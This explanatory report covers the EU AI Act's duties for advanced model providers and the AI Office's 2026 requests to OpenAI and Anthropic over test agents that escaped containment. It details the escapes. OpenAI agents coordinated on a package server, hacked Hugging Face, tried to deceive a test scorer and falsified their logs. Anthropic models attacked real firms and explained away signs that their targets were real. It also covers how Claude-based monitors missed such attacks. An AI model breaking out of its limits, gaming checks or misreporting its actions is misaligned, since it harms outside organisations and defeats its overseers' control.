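# The EU AI Office's October 2026 information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

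## The EU rules for advanced AI models and the office that enforces them

In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, disclosed that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported this on 14 October. The requests concern two incidents of the previous summer, in which AI agents that the companies were testing broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A request for information is a formal demand for documents or answers, but it does not open a case. The Commission still had no case open against either company on 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes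 a spokesperson who said that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January.

### Agents, evaluations and test environments

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by running it inside a program that takes the text, carries out any commands in it, such as opening a web page or running a script, and returns the result to the model as new input. The model then writes its next command. This loop can repeat hundreds of times, often without a person approving each step, until the agent reaches its goal or the program stops it.

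A cybersecurity evaluation tests how well such an agent can hack. Testers typically set up computers with security weaknesses, tell the agent to obtain something stored on them, and record how far it gets. A developer wants to know this before release because customers could use the same skill on real targets. Testers also have a reason to let the agent use its full abilities, since they would otherwise underestimate the danger.

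The test environment is meant to keep the exercise harmless. It is a closed computer system that contains the agent and its practice targets, and the agent is not supposed to leave it. Engineers often call this a sandbox, but the AI Act uses that word for a scheme in which a company develops or tries out a product under a regulator's supervision.

### The AI Act and the models it covers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts began to apply on different dates. Most of it deals with AI systems, roughly the finished applications that people use, and sorts them by risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications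 or scores exams. The other two are limited and minimal risk.

The Act's rules for models are separate from its rules for applications. According to Bertuzzi, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, the Act was at first meant to regulate only applications. After the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022, EU policymakers decided to also cover the large language models that applications are built on.

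EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the changes on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were running late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The amendments took effect on 27 July, as Cooley notes. They postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The core duties of companies that develop models stayed in place.

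Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the whole Act with the changes marked. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude clearly meet this definition, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) more broadly exempts pre-market research, testing and development from the Act. Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers the summer's incidents.

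The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, in writing, before placing its model on the market. The AI Office can then address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it.

### When a model has systemic risk

The Act reserves its stricter duties for models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) ties this risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and companies that build on the models.

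This is hard to apply to a particular model, so the Act gives two ways for a model to qualify, which the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. Under the first, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that standard changes as the best models improve, the Act also sets a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A chip performing 10^15 of these steps a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days.

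The figure measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do, because a developer with better algorithms can build a more capable model with the same computation. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, and Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. If the Commission finds the provider's arguments insufficient, the model still counts as one with systemic risk.

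Under the second route, the Commission designates a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisers. According to a Commission Q&A, the criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. A provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability test, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Developers usually plan how much computation a training run will use, so they can often tell in advance that a model will reach the threshold. The two weeks can therefore begin before training ends. If the Commission learns of a model that its provider has failed to report, it may designate the model without waiting for a notification.

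### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model:

- The provider keeps up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hands this to the AI Office on request.
- It gives companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
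- It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' refusals to let others mine their works.
- It publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.
- It cooperates with the Commission and national authorities when they exercise their powers under the Act.

Providers of open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

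Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- The provider evaluates the model by state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it or provoking it on purpose to find dangerous behaviour.
- It assesses and reduces systemic risks at EU level that may come from the development, the sale or the use of the model.
- It keeps track of serious incidents, a term that Article 3(49) defines by a list of harms, and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay.
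- It ensures adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure the model runs on.

A cybersecurity evaluation is one way of carrying out the first of these duties, so the agents that got loose in the summer did so during the kind of testing the law requires. The duty to assess and reduce risk mentions "development" alongside sale and use, which gives the Commission some basis in the text for looking at what happens inside a laboratory. The cybersecurity duty may fit these events least well, despite its name. Read literally, it requires a company to protect its model, for example against thieves who want to copy it. Protecting other people's computers from the model belongs more naturally under the duty to reduce risk.

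The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the large-scale harms that these providers must address: hacking, models escaping human control, harmful manipulation of people, dangers to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. An agent that leaves its test environment and hacks a company relates to the first two.

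### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 do not specify how many tests make an adequate evaluation, or what a company should do when a test goes wrong. The Code of Practice is meant to supply these details. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it, and it was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The safety and security chapter sets out practices for managing systemic risk and concerns only the few companies covered by Article 55.

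Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding, and a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Signatories can rely on the code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. They can do so until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Following such a standard would give a company a legal presumption of conformity, which the Act does not grant for following the code.

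Kroet (2025) reported just before the rules began to apply that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The Commission's current list has 21 signatories to the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi singles out Meta as the notable non-signatory among leading Western developers.

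By signing, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to use the safety and security chapter to show that they comply with Article 55. The AI Office can therefore check what they did before and after the incidents against fairly concrete commitments, rather than only against the Act's four general sentences.

### Who enforces the rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and in some fields, including general-purpose AI models, enforces them against companies itself. The AI Office does this work for AI models as part of the Commission, unlike many national data protection authorities, which are independent agencies. Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission and provides that every mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission. A decision to open a case against OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore legally be the Commission's own.

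Besides models, the office enforces the Act for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as is the case with ChatGPT and Claude. It does the same for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other AI systems. The office runs a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for businesses that build on someone else's model, so that it can learn of problems that companies do not report.

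According to Bertuzzi, the EU has limited resources and competes with private employers for scarce AI specialists, so the Commission draws on outside scientists and specialised safety firms. People disagree about how the AI Office should use its limited capacity. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told Euronews that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should not focus only on hacking and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights.

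The European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), one of two other advisory bodies, is made up of representatives of the member states. It helps shape the codes of practice, and since the 2026 amendments the Commission must take the utmost account of its opinion when judging whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

The Scientific Panel advises on how to evaluate and classify models. It can also alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which may lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents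 in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Five days later, Euronews reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Duties in 2025, enforcement in 2026

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says that both the general and the additional duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office's powers to enforce them, which include fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, began on 2 August 2026. Until then, the office could ask providers to cooperate but could not penalize them for refusing. OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the enforcement powers began.

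## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had got into part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run the live service. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, and the company did not know whose model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had been taking an internal cybersecurity test.

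Fuller accounts followed, beginning with a 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July (Fortune, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, released a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour.

The second analysis was only partly independent. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days on OpenAI's premises studying about 1,300 records of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, but not how deep the breach went, whether the safeguards were adequate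 or whether OpenAI responded well. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong called these terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested that legislation should force companies to accept outside investigators after serious incidents.

There was so much text that the three investigators also had to give much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found it often unreliable and could not rule out that it had misled them, so their figures are estimates.

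### What the test was meant to measure

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known weakness in some software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, which proves the attack worked. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. For this test, it switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using its models for hacking.

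ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI had also trained the model that did most of the hacking to be highly persistent. In its technical report, OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the test environment. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

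The test environment gave the agents no direct internet access and was supposed to keep them apart. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them do so through an internal package server that could fetch packages from the internet. All the agents shared this server, and they used it to communicate with each other and to get out of the test environment.

### Warnings in May, June and early July

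Agents began misusing the package server two months before the breach. On 12 May, during a training run, one of them left a note there asking for a file it needed. Others found the note and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training or research task created pages on Hugging Face using login tokens they had found exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that this incident was connected to the July breach. An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May.

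On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents continued until their traffic crashed the server on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control. The responders took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to the company, the leaders handling the incident did not yet know how significant the agents' communication was, although other staff had seen it twice.

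OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly in how much they blame the company for not responding sooner. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, has the same sentence with "should have". The warnings matter under the AI Act because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. After three warnings, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape from the test environment.

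### From the test environment to Hugging Face

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. They used a flaw in the rebuilt package server that neither OpenAI nor the server's developer had known about. Late that day, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help on the server, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages.

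On 9 July agents took control of a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. The program gave them a base outside OpenAI, but they did not get into Modal's own platform. The customer was the first outside victim, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed online and posted them for the other agents.

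The break-in at Hugging Face began early on 11 July, when an agent tricked one of the company's servers into disclosing internal information, including credentials for other systems. That afternoon, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Hundreds of agents stopped other work to join the break-in. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one program on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers).

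On 12 and 13 July the agents copied private source code and private test data. One agent changed a private code repository and submitted the change for inclusion in Hugging Face's software, but the change never reached the live service. By then most of the agents were no longer active. A large share had stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

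### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the models broke in to steal the solutions to their test. The outside investigators disagreed, finding that the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, and could therefore produce them, long before the break-in. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says the agents worked this out within four hours.

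The agents held the flags back because a published paper on ExploitGym describes a second check, in which the automated scorer looks at whether an agent obtained its flag through the intended weakness. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected to fail this check. They spent days working on ways to deceive the scorer, and some learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the runs, all of them small trials. Agents then searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked, although some also looked for solutions to particular tasks.

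OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so an agent could have passed by handing in the flag. The attack therefore did not improve the score.

The instructions limited each agent to the specified weakness, and many agents' reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was not allowed. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack or knew of it while it was happening, so the incident counts as a loss of human control as well as a hacking case.

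### Agents, days and models

Wijk and colleagues estimate that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, that about 1,200 of these used the message board and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly. The agents whose runs the investigators studied produced well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, although because of gaps in the records, the data include only slightly more than 90% of it. The estimate of 700 is therefore probably of the right order of magnitude.

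skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The often-repeated figure of about four days is too long. Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions spans four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, but it includes the preparations elsewhere. OpenAI's dates are consistent with the shorter figure, since they show that the agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server on the morning of 11 July and that Hugging Face shut them out two days later.

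Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and only one of them was on the market:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Commercially available | Never intended for release, according to OpenAI |
| Share of the attacking agents | About 5% | About 95% |
| Part in the attack | Repeated a break-in technique, copied some private test data | Found and carried out the main route into Hugging Face |

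OpenAI at first called the second model "pre-release", which suggested it was about to go on sale. A week later it corrected this, saying the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. The difference matters because the AI Act exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the exemption covered the whole incident. That argument is harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

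Sol agents played a small part in the break-in. One ran commands on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing models. OpenAI stresses that these agents ran without the filters that protect the commercial version. OpenAI could therefore argue that the test used a different configuration from the product, although the underlying model was the same.

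The prototype may also have been less separate from OpenAI's products than the word "internal" implies. Wijk and colleagues say they did not examine whether it would have contributed to commercial models indirectly, for example by producing training data for them.

The technical report describes a third model, also unreleased. On 19 July, agents running this model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server. The model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned model, but had different final training. OpenAI does not list it among the models that attacked Hugging Face.

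### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the attack with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts, about a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face then used other AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

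OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's tests were still running, and its agents were already breaking into the company's own research systems. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in those systems, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they alerted Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. This exchange came nine days after OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

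### What the agents reached

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest list of what the agents did. They ran commands on 41 of the server programs that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, and the company's private network and staff messaging system. They also copied some private data to public pages.

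Hugging Face's customers seem to have lost far less. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads. If the agents had altered these, the damage could have spread to everyone who used them.

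According to OpenAI, its models also entered four accounts belonging to other companies' customers during the incident, each on a different service. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

It is unclear whether the attack harmed anyone in the EU. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it was still checking whether partner or customer data was affected, and it did not mention EU users. OpenAI writes that the agents harvested credentials from servers in four cloud regions, but it does not name the regions or the owners of the private datasets.

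### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and removed the package server from the research environment. By 23 July it had shut down the prototype's model family, except for one version that it found and stopped later. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype itself. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

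OpenAI made lasting changes to isolation, monitoring and training. It now runs high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls, so one compromised server should no longer open a path to the internet. Software monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If it raises a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

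OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also says the instructions and software around its commercial models can make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym over 100 times less likely. OpenAI got both results from its own tests after the breach, and METR and Redwood Research did not assess them. The results suggest that OpenAI already had effective protections in its products but had not applied them to its most dangerous tests.

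### Hugging Face's demands and the lawsuit

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration on 21 July. Later that month, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he asked OpenAI for the complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. These demands were not a lawsuit, and OpenAI had agreed to neither when the article appeared.

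Schneier, a security expert, asked in early August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

On 29 September a third party, the nonprofit public interest law group LASST, sued OpenAI in a California state court. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants the court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI calls the suit without merit. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California law by failing to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's technical report partly supports the claim that it knew, since staff had seen agents reach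 the internet in May and take over an internal server by early July. The report does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July.

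## Anthropic's models reach three outside organisations

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. By the next day it had found three. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how three of its Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the live systems of three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

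On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and withdrew part of its explanation for the first three. Nobody at the company had noticed any of the four when they happened. The fourth happened in January and came to light in August. The earliest of the other three happened in April, and the internal model's written reasoning gives the date as June 2026. All four therefore happened while the AI Act's duties for model providers already applied, but before the AI Office could enforce them.

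### An open connection in a closed test

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, had built the test environments in all four cases. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a hidden flag, but each test had a fictional story, such as an attack on a made-up company.

Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew of the error before the July review. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking, though the models kept their safety training.

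Other precautions could have caught the mistake. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have checked for internet connections before the tests and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic writes that each of its first three cases involved a different scenario. The companies may mean different things by "scenario". If Anthropic's description is right, the fault affected several exercises. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular also ran the environment in a separate incident involving OpenAI models, which OpenAI reported on 4 August.

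### What the models reached

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its assigned target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it instead. Three other runs of the test ended with attacks on the same company.

Anthropic's July account of this case mentions stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September account describes more serious actions. Anthropic writes that the model downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted a user account.

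Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The model's plan was for an employee of the fictional company to install the package. Instead, 15 outside systems ran it in less than an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages for malware. One of these systems, run by a company the model had no prior information about, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

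The internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then searched for other targets, scanned roughly 9,000 and broke into one company's application, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

In the January case, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software. The model tried to end it seven more times during the run. It also gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

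In three of the four cases, a model looked beyond its assigned target after failing to reach or solve it. OpenAI's agents had also looked for ways out when they were stuck on impossible tasks. Anthropic does not name the victims or their countries, so it is unclear whether any are in the EU.

### What the models took their targets to be

In July Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model act as its developer intends. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It now faults the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence against continuing the task.

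The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

Anthropic tested this belief by showing other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of these results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions.

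Anthropic also restarted the model from points shortly before it committed to the plan and added signs that the network was real. At one of these points, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with the attack about as often as before. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

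So Mythos 5 could recognise a real system and stop, but it stopped only when it was nearly certain the system was real. These experiments don't establish that it was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and considers its own attempts to read the model's internal state inconclusive.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it described the company and its users as real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In reruns, more evidence that the business was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. A sentence stating which targets were allowed might therefore have prevented the most damaging case that Anthropic disclosed in July.

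The internal research model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet and mistook neighbouring systems on the network for other contestants' targets. In July, Anthropic presented this model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign because it was the newest of the three models. But when the company reran the end of the attack, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

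Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. It released the version without these exercises, largely because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In July, Anthropic had mainly blamed the settings of a test environment. Its September account also points to how it trained and checked a model that it went on to release, which matters for its duties under Article 55.

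### Finding the cases and telling the victims

The July review covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic also informed PyPI. The July report lists no public authority among those the company had told.

That review missed the January case because the AI-assisted search had overlooked a set of records of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, one of the two nonprofits that had studied OpenAI's agents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records from tests, training and other uses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious and found no further case of similar severity.

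Anthropic's own experiments show a weakness in using Claude to check Claude. One of its monitoring systems, also built on a Claude model, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the attacker's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with access to that reasoning and about 50% without it.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement initially covers eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR's list of updates included no report on the investigation as of 23 November, but the list also omits METR's investigation of OpenAI.

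The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so this incident is separate from the four at Irregular.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic says both kinds of test had resumed by 31 August, with monitoring software. If a model tries to leave the test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

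The company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers first have the model try to break out under close supervision.
- They confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- They tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
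- They monitor the model throughout and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular has gone further and cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

Newer models still cause concern. In simulated exercises with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour, and that the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that the situation was fake.

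### How the two companies' cases differ

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the escape | Agents exploited an unknown flaw in a package server | A configuration error left the internet connection open |
| Apparent aim | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so as to deceive it | To find the flag in the assigned exercise |
| Scale | About 700 agents, many of them cooperating, attacked Hugging Face | Seven runs in four cases, with one agent in each |
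| Detection | Hugging Face noticed first, and OpenAI made the connection about a week later | Anthropic found the cases in its own records, up to seven months later |
| Market status of the models | One commercial model and one internal prototype | Two models since released, an early version of a third, and an internal research model |

In its own comparison in July, Anthropic stressed that it had found the cases through a proactive review. This is true, but it began the review only because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic also claimed that the failure was mainly operational and that its newest model had stopped when it should have. The September analysis weakened both claims.

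The two companies' models still differed in how they got out. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had worked together or hidden their actions, whereas OpenAI's agents shared a message board and some falsified their records. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs.

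Whether a model was already on the market may matter most under the AI Act. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic says it regularly runs its tests before release. If Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were not yet on the market at the time, Anthropic could invoke the research exemption more easily than OpenAI, even though its models caused real damage.

### Meta's disclosure

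Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Willison (2026), in *6th August 2026*, quotes a spokesperson who blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the model was supposed to hack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name. The Opus 4.7 case was very similar, but it is unclear whether the victim was the same. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter who said it changed the company's internal systems. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed the model's name or the fuller account. Meta was still investigating later in August, according to SiliconANGLE.

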